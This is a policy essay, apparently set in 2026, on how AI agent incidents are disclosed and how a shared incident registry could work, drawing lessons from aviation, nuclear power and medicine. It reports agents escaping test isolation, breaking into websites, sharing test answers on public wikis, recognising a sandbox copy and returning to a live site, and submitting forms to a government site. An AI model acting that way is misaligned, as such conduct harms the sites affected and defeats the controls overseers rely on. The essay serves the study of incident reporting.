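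These delays are not unusual. Manifold Security, which sells AI security products, compiled 59 public incidents from July 2025 to September 2026 in which agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that the median time from an agent's first action to disclosure was 70 days. The true median is probably longer, because the list leaves out incidents that companies have yet to disclose. Only 24% of the disclosures fully explained the root cause, and 12% gave the exact model and version. Without those details, another developer may learn that something went wrong but not what to look for in its own logs.

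Long delays also make it harder for victims to check a developer's account. If an organisation deletes its access logs after 60 days and is notified on day 84, it can no longer use them to see what the agent did. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* advises potential victims to keep logs for longer, and cites the Australian and Philadelphian delays as well as the roughly four months Google took to confirm its May incident. The writer is an executive at Mitiga, a security company, and so has a commercial interest, but late notices can outlast log retention periods regardless.

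Some delay is reasonable, because a victim may need time to fix a weakness before the public hears of it, and a developer with many incidents has to decide which to deal with first. In September OpenAI was notifying third parties on a rolling basis, starting with cases where its models might have bypassed security controls, made an online service less available, or otherwise harmed a site through misaligned behaviour. It had notified dozens of them and published anonymised summaries. Zvi quotes this policy in *What Also Happened* but accuses OpenAI of releasing the news slowly, often on Friday afternoons.

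A developer may also fear that candour will be used against it in court. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) observes that a report explaining what failed, and when engineers knew, would help other developers prevent a repeat but would also help anyone suing the company. The risk is real, since a safety group sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach.

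Outsiders found some of the activity themselves. Reuters reported that thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had traded test answers on an abandoned German wiki. Volunteers then kept finding more such sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). The Indian Express counts ten or more sites. Later in September, Nolan's *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites* (2026) described undisclosed attacks on Australian government sites, an American data site and the University of New Mexico.

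Volunteers could find the wiki messages because the agents had left them on public pages. An agent that quietly copied private files would leave traces mainly in the logs of its victim and its developer. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, warned in July that developers may lack the monitoring to catch such behaviour. If so, the known incidents are only part of the total.

### Events that reporting laws missed

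California and the European Union already had incident-reporting rules when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. But according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers and from voluntary disclosures by developers, victims and government testers.

California officials said that the Hugging Face breach fell below the state's threshold for compulsory reporting. Nobody was hurt, so the breach could probably have counted as a critical safety incident only under the exception for models that deceive their developers. That exception requires both deception and evidence of a greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's agents got round the controls that were supposed to isolate them, but evading a control is not always deception, and a break-in at one company does not necessarily show that greater risk. The officials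 may have thought that the breach failed one or both conditions.

The threshold therefore depends mostly on how much damage an event does, but its cause matters more to other developers. A flaw that lets agents out of a test environment is equally worth knowing about whether the agents then injure someone or copy a few files.

The EU's rules reached further in this case, and OpenAI did notify EU authorities. Developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agree to report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. They then send updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident (Future of Life Institute, *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications*, 2025). The reports must cover the chain of events and the root cause. Signatories must also monitor news reports, research papers and incident databases,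 and give outsiders a clear way to report problems. These last two duties could speed up detection when a victim has already gone public, as Hugging Face had by 16 July.

However, GovAI notes that the EU does not require incidents to be independently investigated or developers to routinely share the lessons with the rest of the industry. An EU regulator might therefore know what went wrong at one developer while that developer's competitors kept running tests with the same flaw.

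OpenAI let outsiders study the Hugging Face breach, though it was not obliged to. Two employees of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at its offices. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings on how the agents behaved. The report does not cover OpenAI's own investigation process, so it is little help in judging how thoroughly OpenAI searched for other incidents.

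### The federal guidance of October 2026

On 16 October three American agencies published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents. The agencies were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA). The practices apply mainly to agents that have not yet been released, which California's threshold had barely covered.

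The agencies defined a new kind of event, the control incident. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* defines it as one or more agents taking "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the operator's policies, controls or security measures. These may be explicit or implicit, but must serve to define the agent's task or ensure human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversary directed it. If an attacker hides commands in a web page and an agent obeys them, the agencies treat the action as instructed. A control near miss is a near miss in the usual sense in which the risk of a control incident was also imminent or reasonably foreseeable.

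Hoefer distinguishes a control incident from an ordinary cybersecurity incident, in which a computer system or its data is the target. In a control incident, the AI system is the source of the problem, and the incident can happen without affecting anyone outside the developer. One event can be both. The July attack was a cybersecurity incident for Hugging Face and a control incident for OpenAI.

Other cases are harder to classify. Between May and August, an Anthropic model was meant to practise on a copy of a government form. The copy failed to load, and the model submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department's live website. Hoefer thinks this looks much like a control incident, because the model left the practice environment on its own. In the Philadelphia case, the instructions forbade Claude to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, make purchases or submit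 anything destructive, but did not rule out submitting forms. The false tip would count as a control incident only if Claude broke an implicit rule and the action was significant. Two developers could judge those conditions differently and so report different events.

The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* reports that the agencies also want developers to keep evidence, including the model's weights and its training, testing and deployment environments, as far as an investigation needs them. Hoefer adds that developers should keep tamper-resistant logs, reconstruct what the agents did, analyse the root cause and write a report afterwards.

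Investigators may need more than logs, because an AI system can behave differently when someone repeats the same test. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports that participants at a NIST workshop in May raised this problem. The model may also change. An unreleased research prototype carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI had trained it further without saving a copy, investigators could no longer have questioned or retested the version that did it.

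Under the guidance, developers would voluntarily share information about control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA. Where appropriate, they would also tell the public "as early as feasible", with no set deadline. A few days earlier, the White House's AI task force had said that developers must disclose incidents immediately. On about 15 October, the task force put Emil Michael, a defence official, in charge of designing a process for these disclosures.

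TechRadar criticises the guidance for addressing only the organisations that train, test or deploy agents and not those that agents might attack. By its writer's count, about half of the roughly 30 cases that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October affected an outside party. He also objects that the guidance excludes actions that an attacker instructed. Excluding them makes sense for studying how agents depart from their instructions, but a victim needs to hear about a break-in whether or not an attacker instructed it.

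### Two accounts of one test

In November two organisations published separate accounts of the same incident. Trajectory Labs, a company that evaluates AI models, had run an alignment test in October in which agents probed the website of Epoch AI, a research institute that studies trends in AI. Epoch AI reports in *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* that the agents also impersonated its staff but did not access any private data.

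Neely (2026) summarises both accounts in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*. Trajectory Labs had given the agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched Epoch's live website for answers that did not exist. When Trajectory Labs redirected them to a local copy, they recognised it as a copy and twice returned to the real site. Trajectory Labs described its own failures in detail, including a gap in oversight while a manager was on medical leave.

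Other evaluators can use a detail like that one. When agents find a way back to a live website, the fix may be technical, such as a stricter limit on network access. The manager's absence suggests that somebody else must be ready to watch the test and stop it. An outsider reading only the website's logs could have discovered the first problem but not the second.

Epoch proposed three minimum standards for evaluators: informed consent before a test, active monitoring during it and full reporting afterwards. A request for consent would have told Epoch to expect the agents, but evaluators can only ask for consent if they know in advance which sites a test will involve. Nobody had planned the attack on Hugging Face, so nobody could have asked for its consent. Monitoring would help in both cases because it does not require predicting where an agent will go.

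No regulator required either account. Neely argues that each organisation was disciplined by knowing that the other would publish, though he concedes that two accounts are little evidence and that both organisations had reputations to protect. This pressure is weaker when the affected party doesn't know what happened. The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip only because Anthropic told them, so Anthropic had no reason to fear that they would publish first.

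## Keeping a shared record of incidents

Developers published their accounts of the 2026 incidents separately, at different times and in different formats. Competitors had to find each account and work out whether any two described the same failure. A shared registry would bring the accounts together so that someone could notice a failure that recurs across companies. Aviation and nuclear power each built such a system after an accident that closely resembled an earlier, harmless event elsewhere.

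### Two accidents with harmless precedents

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was descending through cloud towards Dulles airport, near Washington. A controller cleared it for the approach when it was 44 miles away. The captain took this to mean he could go down to 1,800 feet at once, and the aircraft flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. The NTSB's official report, *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975), attributed the crew's decision to descend to unclear air traffic procedures that pilots and controllers understood differently.

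About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and landed safely. When they looked at the chart afterwards, they realised they had descended too early. They told United, which had begun a programme that January to let crews report anonymously and without punishment. United raised the matter with the control tower at Dulles but saw no need to make recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the national regulator. It warned its own crews that "cleared for approach" generally left them responsible for their own altitude, but other airlines' crews did not get the warning.

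The FAA had no formal system for pilots or controllers to report dangerous air traffic procedures around airports. Witnesses told the investigators that people also kept quiet because they feared punishment. The NTSB regretted that the United incident had not been freely reported and investigated, since the airline's warning might then have reached everyone. But a registry might not have prevented the crash, because TWA and the US Air Force had already told the FAA that pilots could misunderstand the phrase, and the FAA had not resolved the problem.

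On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania stuck open and let cooling water escape from a reactor for more than two hours. A gauge showed the water level rising in one part of the system, so the operators thought there was too much water and cut the emergency supply from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the reactor core was left without water and was severely damaged.

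In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox. The operators also wrongly interfered with the emergency water. They were luckier, because the reactor was running at only 9% power and someone closed a backup valve after about 20 minutes. According to the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, both the manufacturer and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) investigated, but neither told other plants what operators should do. A Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in an internal memo that the same event at full power would quite possibly have damaged the fuel. An NRC official and an engineer at another power company also gave warnings, but these did not reach the plants either.

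In *TMI Lessons*, Devanney describes how the owner of Three Mile Island sued the NRC for $4 billion for failing to tell it about the Davis-Besse event. The court found that the NRC had listed the event in a routine monthly report to all plants. That bare entry was of little use to an operator who needed to know that a rising gauge could be misleading. Even a better report might have arrived late, because summaries of events at other plants sometimes took months to reach the staff who trained operators at Three Mile Island.

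### How aviation and nuclear power share reports

In May 1975 the FAA invited pilots, controllers and others to report hazards. Many pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which had no power to punish them, began collecting the reports instead. The programme became the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

A pilot who has misread a clearance can send NASA an account of what happened. Analysts read it, call the pilot if they need more detail, and remove anything that would identify the people involved. They add the account to a public database, and if the hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reported it within ten days. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

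American nuclear plants must report certain events to the NRC. After Three Mile Island, their owners also founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which collects reports of equipment failures and human errors from its members. Its staff pick out events that could happen elsewhere, work out the causes and send recommendations to every plant. During peer inspections, they check whether members have acted on the most important ones. Plants therefore don't have to find the lessons for themselves, as they did with the NRC's monthly list of events.

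An AI registry could borrow from both systems. Like the nuclear institute, it would get most of its reports from companies. But an engineer who saw an escape that their employer wanted to hide might need the kind of protection pilots have in order to report it.

### What five developers can see together

Suppose agents escape from a certain kind of test environment once in every million runs on average, and five developers each make a million runs. One escape might look like a fluke, but a second would suggest a recurring fault. If escapes happen independently and at a constant average rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution. When the expected number of recorded escapes is m, the chance of recording none is e^(−m) and the chance of recording exactly one is me^(−m), so the chance of recording at least two is 1 − e^(−m)(1 + m).

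| Record | Expected number (m) | Chance of at least one | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer with complete logs | 1 | 63% | 26% |
| All five, reporting every escape | 5 | 99% | 96% |
| All five, reporting half | 2.5 | 92% | 71% |
| All five, reporting a tenth | 0.5 | 39% | 9% |

If the five developers report every escape, they are almost certain to see the fault recur. If they report only a tenth of their escapes, the registry is worse at finding the fault than one developer reading its own complete logs. The registry does as well as that single developer when members report a fifth of their escapes, and they must report about a third for it to have an even chance of recording the fault twice. Getting existing members to report twice as much would help as much as doubling the number of members.

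The Poisson assumption often fails because escapes with a common cause come in clusters. A single wrongly connected test network could let out dozens of agents in a week and none afterwards, and all those reports would be evidence of one fault. The calculation also assumes that the developers have the same weakness. If it exists only in one company's software, the other four million runs provide no evidence about it. Somebody also has to recognise that two reports describe the same fault, which is difficult if one developer files it as a network error and another as deception by the model.

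### Missing reports, duplicates and missing totals

A reporting rate as low as a tenth is realistic. In 2006 Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies that estimated what share of adverse drug reactions go unreported, and the median estimate was 94%. If AI developers failed to report the same share of events, the chance of recording the escape twice would be about 4%.

Comparing a registry with an independent list can show how much the registry is missing. Suppose a registry contains 30 escapes, researchers find 40 by searching the logs of affected websites, and 20 are on both lists. The registry contains half of the escapes the researchers found, so it probably contains about half of all escapes, which would put the total at about 60. This works only if escapes on one list are no more likely than the rest to be on the second. In practice, both lists will tend to include the most conspicuous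 escapes, so the true total will be higher than the estimate.

Counts of AI incidents already disagree. A TechRadar article counts more than 80, while developers disclosed roughly 30. The difference may come partly from cases that developers did not disclose and partly from different ways of counting, since one faulty test can produce several break-ins. AISI, for instance, found 19 cases in 10 runs.

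Duplicate reports make a problem look more common than it is. When a medical device fails, the manufacturer, the hospital and the patient may each report it to the US Food and Drug Administration. Likewise, Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR all published accounts of the July attack, and a registry that didn't check for duplicates might count three attacks. Comparing dates and victims would usually reveal duplicates, and giving each event a single reference number would help prevent them.

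The number of reports also means little without the amount of use. The FDA cautions that its device reports alone cannot establish how often a device fails, partly because they do not show how often people use it. Suppose one developer reports 12 escapes in 1.2 million runs and another reports 4 in 100,000. The first has three times as many escapes but a quarter of the rate. If the registry published only the number of escapes, the safer developer would look worse and have a reason to report less. Developers may regard their exact number of runs as a commercial secret, but a range, such as one to two million, would be enough to avoid this mistake.

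### Choices in designing an AI registry

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) compares nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries. The systems differ in purpose, who reports and to whom, what counts as an incident, and what happens after a report. Most of these design choices involve trade-offs.

Compulsory reporting covers companies that would rather keep quiet, but legislators have to define in advance what a company must report. California's definition left out the Hugging Face breach. A voluntary system can accept events that nobody thought to define, but its managers will not know how many go unreported. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024) draws on other sectors to argue for combining the two. For instance, a law could require reports of serious harm, while a voluntary channel took everything else.

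A voluntary channel is well suited to reporting near misses, which are usually more common than accidents and can have the same causes, as at Davis-Besse. Near misses are also harder to define, and staff need a way to sort the reports because too many trivial ones could hide the important ones. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) advises developers to set criteria and severity scores for both incidents and near misses, but leaves the scores to future work. Until there is a common scale, two developers could give the same event very different scores.

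Public reports let outsiders check developers' claims, while confidential ones encourage people to be frank. The aviation system gets some of both benefits by publishing accounts without names. This would be harder in AI because there are few frontier developers, and the details of an incident often identify the developer involved. For example, anyone who read about an agent entering an Australian health portal would know that it was OpenAI's.

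Legal protection can make up for some of the lost anonymity. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests a safe harbour that would shield companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. A narrow safe harbour would stop claimants from using the report in court but still let them sue over the incident with other evidence. A broader one would bring in more reports but might leave victims without compensation. The paper also suggests that developers could pay a deposit when they join a voluntary scheme and get it back gradually if they take part in good faith.

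In November the Trump administration's task force urged agencies to limit liability for cybersecurity incidents, but news reports disagree about who would benefit. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, describes a 12-month limit meant to encourage AI companies to report serious incidents. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for organisations whose defences AI had overwhelmed, which might protect a victim such as Hugging Face without giving OpenAI any new reason to report. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* fits Geller's narrower account, mentioning legal protection only for providers of critical infrastructure such as banks and energy companies. It adds that a 2015 law protecting businesses that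 share information about digital threats was due to expire in December.

Whoever runs the registry needs the trust of the people who report to it. A regulator can compel reports and offer legal protection, but developers may fear that it will punish them. An industry body may get more detail from its members, but it has an interest in making them look good. A US agency might work for American developers but struggle to persuade Chinese ones to disclose their weaknesses.

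Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that reporting should cover everyone who supplies or deploys a model, because the original developer of an open-weight model often cannot observe incidents. They note that New York's new AI safety law gives some companies a reason to avoid reporting, and recommend making reports less burdensome to file and setting strong rules on conflicts of interest.

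Finally, the registry has to decide who may read each report. Engineers at other developers need enough technical detail to find the same weakness, but attackers could use that detail too. Cybersecurity teams already label documents to show how far readers may share them. The federal guidance, for example, carries a label that lets anyone share it. A registry could restrict a report on an unrepaired fault to developers and evaluators, then publish a summary after the repair. If only the largest developers could read the full reports, smaller ones might repeat mistakes that the largest already understood.

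### What existed by December 2026

Several public databases collect AI incidents. The best known, the AI Incident Database, has more than 2,000 reports of harm from AI systems in use, but it does not track near misses. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that the few independent databases rely mainly on news reports and other public accounts. These databases are useful for studying harms that reached the press, but they could not have warned a developer about an escape that another developer had kept secret.

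The Frontier Model Forum's members, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have agreed to share information privately. According to the Future of Life Institute, the agreement covers flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Outsiders can't tell how members use the agreement, or whether they report cases such as an agent escaping through a badly configured test network, which might reveal a flaw the agreement covers. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026) included autonomous action and loss of control among the risks that call for timely notification. Anthropic nevertheless began its large review of past tests only after OpenAI's public announcement in July, and there is no public sign that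 the Forum had alerted it sooner.

The US government was still designing its own process. At its first meeting in October, the task force planned ways for developers to warn the government early of "breaches, hacks, jailbreaks, and other issues", as quoted in NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to ignore its safeguards.) Jay Clayton, who leads the task force, said it was considering compulsory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force's recommendations are due about 1 February 2027, 120 days after it was created on 4 October. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), published in November, still listed sharing incident information as future work.

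In early December, companies that had signed the White House Accord promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. They also wanted an independent committee to meet by 31 January 2027 and assess whether they were keeping the accord, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). An auditor may discover that a developer has hidden an incident, but that alone won't help another developer find the same fault.

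Singapore's plan was closer to a shared registry. At an online meeting of leaders on 28 October, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed a small pilot in which interested countries and other parties would agree on common incident categories and what information to share, then explore how to exchange it securely. He cited aviation's study of near misses as a model, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore proposes AI incident reporting pilot to boost AI safety*. CNA's *Interested parties, countries can come together to launch AI incident reporting pilot* reports that participation could be voluntary. Wong also wanted reports from governments and businesses that use AI, since they see failures that developers may miss. Starting small would let participants find practical problems with little effort, but the pilot would reveal little about escapes during training and testing if no frontier developers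 joined.

GovAI concentrated on existing laws in American states and the EU. In September it made seven recommendations:

1. Require developers to report near misses.
2. Cover incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use.
3. Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses.
4. Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is responsible for it.
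5. Specify what data developers must preserve.
6. Test safe harbours that encourage early and candid reports.
7. Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do so, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would make it harder for an event like the Hugging Face breach to fall outside a reporting law. The last would address the failure at Davis-Besse, where investigators understood the danger but other plants did not hear of it. Developers still might not be able to search one another's reports, since a regulator could publish just a summary.

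As of 4 December 2026, there was no publicly known registry where competing frontier developers recorded both incidents and near misses in a common format, including those from training and internal use, stated how many runs they had made, and could search one another's entries. Public databases lack most private incidents, the Forum's agreement has no published format or results, and reports to governments do not automatically reach competitors.

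### Whether norms need a registry

Developers may be able to form norms without such a registry. A single well-publicised event can prompt a search of old tests, as at Anthropic, or a proposal for common standards, as at Epoch AI. A record also doesn't guarantee that anyone will change their behaviour, as the NRC's monthly list showed.

A registry would matter more for faults that are rare or undramatic at any one company. If an agent briefly reaches the internet and does nothing, its developer may quietly fix the connection. Five similar reports from five developers might persuade them all to adopt a stricter rule for test networks. The registry could also help them judge whether the rule worked. If reported escapes fell from ten per million runs to two after they adopted it, they would have some reason to keep the rule, provided they had not just begun reporting fewer of the escapes that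 occurred.

Confidentiality, however, limits how much a registry can do to sustain a norm. If a registry removes developers' names to encourage honest reports, other developers might learn that someone is still connecting test agents to the internet, but they wouldn't know whom to criticise.

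## Turning known harm into a professional or industry norm

United Airlines and Babcock & Wilcox each knew of a dangerous mistake before it led to a disaster elsewhere, but the rest of their industries carried on as before. Even a warning that reaches everyone may change little, because people can read about an accident, feel sorry for the victims and conclude that it has nothing to do with them.

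Suppose one developer publishes a full account of how its agent escaped from a test. Its competitors are much more likely to adopt a common rule if four conditions hold:

1. They agree on the cause. If one developer blames a badly connected network and another blames how the model was trained, they will fix different things.
2. They see themselves as exposed. A developer that puts the escape down to its rival's carelessness has no reason to change.
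3. They have a simple rule to adopt, such as never testing an agent on a machine with internet access. Others can copy a rule like that and notice when somebody breaks it.
4. Ignoring the rule costs something, whether a lost lawsuit, a higher insurance premium or the disapproval of colleagues.

Nobody has proved that a norm needs all four, but they help explain why some professions changed their practice after a series of deaths while others changed only partly.

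### Heart transplants after 1968

Christiaan Barnard performed the first human heart transplant in Cape Town in December 1967. Norman Shumway followed at Stanford on 6 January 1968, and hospitals around the world rushed to do the same. Surgeons carried out 104 transplants that year, but only 10 patients survived, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *50 Years of Heart Transplants*. The main problem was that patients' bodies rejected the new hearts.

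Almost at once, three eminent cardiologists, including the new president of their professional college, called for a transplant moratorium of at least three months, according to Time. Senator Walter Mondale proposed a presidential commission to study medical research, and some surgeons feared it would end up ruling on every transplant. Neither proposal stopped the operations, most of which took place later that year.

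Heart transplants slowed after patient deaths had accumulated. Fox and Swazey report in *Heart Transplant Moratorium* that the Montreal Heart Institute suspended its programme in January 1969, and that by that spring and summer surgeons in the field were admitting to a "guarded outlook". In 1970 surgeons performed only 18 heart transplants worldwide, and Stanford Magazine's *A surgeon with heart* describes most hospitals as observing a moratorium.

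It is unclear how far this was a norm. No authority had ordered a halt, and Fox and Swazey found that people in those years kept asking whether a moratorium had already occurred. Many hospitals could have stopped because of their own results alone, without knowing what other hospitals were doing. If each patient had a one in ten chance of surviving, a hospital that did three transplants had a 73% chance of losing all three patients.

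Shumway's team at Stanford continued to transplant hearts. At first, surgeons could recognise rejection only from changes in the heart's electrical activity, and by then it was usually too late. The team began taking small samples of heart tissue, which let them detect rejection earlier. By 1983 a new drug, cyclosporine, was making rejection rarer and less severe, and the number of transplant programmes grew again.

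The other hospitals did not resume the operation when Stanford carried on, although a prisoner's dilemma would predict that they would. They had little to gain by offering an operation that killed most of its patients. Restraint of this kind is easy to keep while a product fails, so the moratorium is weaker evidence about products that work well for their buyers but endanger other people. If Stanford had stopped too, surgeons might have taken longer to learn how to make the operation safe.

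### Anaesthesia monitoring in 1986

American anaesthetists developed their standards more deliberately. From the mid-1970s, patients injured under anaesthesia won large awards in court, and in 1982 a television programme warned that 6,000 people would die or suffer brain damage. At Harvard's nine teaching hospitals, anaesthetists made up 3% of the faculty but accounted for more than 12% of malpractice payouts. Eichhorn, who helped write the standards that followed, reports these figures in *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* (2020).

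Harvard insured itself against malpractice. *From the Literature* (Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues, 1987) recounts that Harvard's insurer asked whether major accidents were preventable, which led a committee to review past claims and incidents. The committee concluded that closer monitoring of patients would help, and in 1985 Harvard introduced compulsory standards for monitoring patients during anesthesia. *Standards for patient monitoring during anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (1986) reports that the department had expected resistance but met none.

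The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) adopted similar standards in October 1986. Its committee had studied case files from Harvard's insurer and the State of Washington, as well as the society's own collection of closed malpractice claims, according to Eichhorn's *ASA Adopts Basic Monitoring Standards*. The claims files served as a kind of registry of accidents across many hospitals, and because insurers had paid out on the claims, the accidents were hard to dismiss as trivial.

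The rules were short. A qualified person had to stay in the room throughout the anaesthetic and continually check the patient's oxygen, breathing, circulation and temperature. The rules also required blood pressure and heart rate readings at least every five minutes, and an alarm that would sound if a ventilator came loose. Into the 1980s, some anaesthetists left patients on a ventilator while they took a break, and the standards banned this.

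The committee also considered requiring pulse oximeters, which measure the oxygen in a patient's blood through the skin. The devices were expensive and not every hospital could get one yet, so in 1986 the society only encouraged their use. It made them compulsory in 1989. Requiring only what everybody could do at first made agreement easier, and most anaesthetists were already doing much of it in their own way.

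The committee called its rules "standards" rather than "guidelines", which mattered in court. According to Eichhorn, an anaesthetist who wilfully departed from them and injured a patient would certainly lose a malpractice case. Those who complied could hope for cheaper insurance. Harvard's premiums for anaesthetists fell by 33% in 1989, and by 66% between 1986 and 1991.

The evidence that the standards saved lives is weaker than their success suggests. *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*, a review by Islam and Auerbach, found that anaesthetists had adopted the standards almost universally on "only speculative evidence of their benefit". The Harvard hospitals had 11 major accidents due solely to anaesthesia in more than a million cases between 1976 and 1988, and only one came after the standards took effect in mid-1985. That difference was not statistically significant.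 If the risk had never changed and a quarter of the cases fell after mid-1985, there would be about a 20% chance of one accident or none in that period.

A randomised trial of 20,802 surgical patients also failed to show that pulse oximetry reduced deaths or complications, although staff who used it detected more episodes of low oxygen. Eichhorn treats the fall in premiums as a form of proof. Insurers evidently expected to pay out less, but safer drugs and better training arrived in the same years and may have been partly responsible.

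A profession can therefore adopt a norm quickly, without knowing how well it works, because the rule looks sensible and breaking it is expensive. Once the norm is in place, it may be too late to find out, because nobody will agree to be anaesthetised without monitoring for the sake of a comparison.

### Power morcellators in 2014

A power morcellator is a surgical tool that cuts tissue into pieces small enough to remove through a tiny incision. Gynaecologists used it to take out wombs and fibroids (growths in the womb that are usually harmless). In April 2014 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) discouraged this use, because a few apparent fibroids turn out to be cancers that the blades can spread through the abdomen. Johnson & Johnson, the leading maker, suspended sales that month and withdrew its devices from the market in July.

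Several smaller makers did not follow and kept selling their morcellators. In November the FDA asked manufacturers to add its most prominent type of warning to the label. Some hospitals stopped using the devices and some insurers stopped paying for them, so use fell even though the makers never agreed on a limit.

The three cases compare as follows.

| Condition | Heart transplants | Anaesthesia | Morcellators |
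|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed cause | Rejection of the new heart | Staff noticing too late that a patient lacked oxygen | Blades spreading a hidden cancer, though doctors disputed how often |
| Sense of exposure | Many hospitals had lost their own patients | All anaesthetists faced high premiums | All makers sold similar devices, but the leader had the most to lose |
| Simple rule | Stop operating | Stay in the room and monitor four things | None in common: some stopped selling and others added a warning |
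| Cost of ignoring it | More deaths and a damaged reputation | A lost lawsuit and dearer insurance | Possible lawsuits, offset by the leader's former customers |

The main difference between the morcellator makers and the anaesthetists was what they stood to gain by ignoring the example. An anaesthetist who left the room won no patients from colleagues who stayed. When Johnson & Johnson withdrew its morcellators, hospitals that still wanted one had to buy it from another maker. AI developers are closer to the makers in this respect, since a customer refused by one developer can go to another.

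### How much organisations learn from failure

These cases could be exceptions. In *Failing to Learn?*, Madsen and Desai (2010) used orbital rocket launches to test whether organisations usually learn from one another's failures. According to Winnipeg Agilist's *Celebrate failure part 1* (2012), their data covered 4,663 launches by 36 organisations in nine countries, from Sputnik in October 1957 to March 2004. Between 9% and 10% of the launches failed. Winnipeg Agilist puts the number of failures at 443, while strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure* puts it at 426.

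Madsen and Desai found that an organisation's launches became less likely to fail as its past failures accumulated, whereas past successes made no clear difference. In a passage that Winnipeg Agilist reprints, they also report strong evidence that organisations learned from other organisations' failures. Organisations learned more from large failures than from small ones.

Organisations also retained lessons from failures for longer. After a year they had kept 89% of what they had learned from failures, but only 34% of what they had learned from successes. If those rates stayed constant, after five years they would have kept about 56% of the lessons from failures and less than 1% of those from successes.

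Organizations can fail to learn from near misses. In 2002 a piece of insulation broke off the space shuttle Atlantis and damaged a booster rocket, but the mission succeeded and NASA did little in response, according to *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (University of Colorado Denver, 2010). The next year the same kind of accident destroyed Columbia and killed its crew of seven. An investigation then recommended 29 changes.

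Like frontier AI, the launch industry has a small number of large organisations and failures that are expensive and hard to hide. But a rocket explosion is obvious to everyone, while the agent incidents of 2026 did little visible damage, which makes them more like the Atlantis flight than the loss of Columbia. Madsen and Desai measured whether organisations failed less often, which two rocket makers could achieve with quite different repairs. Their study is therefore evidence that competitors learn from known failures, but not that they converge on the same rule.

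The usual method of measuring learning from failure may also be unreliable. Bennett and Snyder (2017), in *The Empirics of Learning from Failure*, simulated 1,000 attempts at a task, each with a 1% chance of failing regardless of earlier results. No learning was possible, yet the usual analysis showed significant learning from failure. When they repeated the simulation, they got false positives about half the time, instead of the expected rate of about 5%.

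This happens because of how the analysis counts experience. Between failures, the number of past successes keeps rising while the number of past failures stays the same. Every such stretch ends in a failure, so successes seem to make failure more likely. Each failure raises the failure count by one and is usually followed by a new run of successes, so failures seem to make the next failure less likely.

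Bennett and Snyder list Madsen and Desai's paper among those that used this kind of analysis. They did not rerun the paper's analysis, so its conclusions may still be right. But when they studied liver transplants with a method that avoids the problem, comparing operations just after a failure with other operations, they found no direct evidence of learning from failure.

### Surgeons who learned from colleagues

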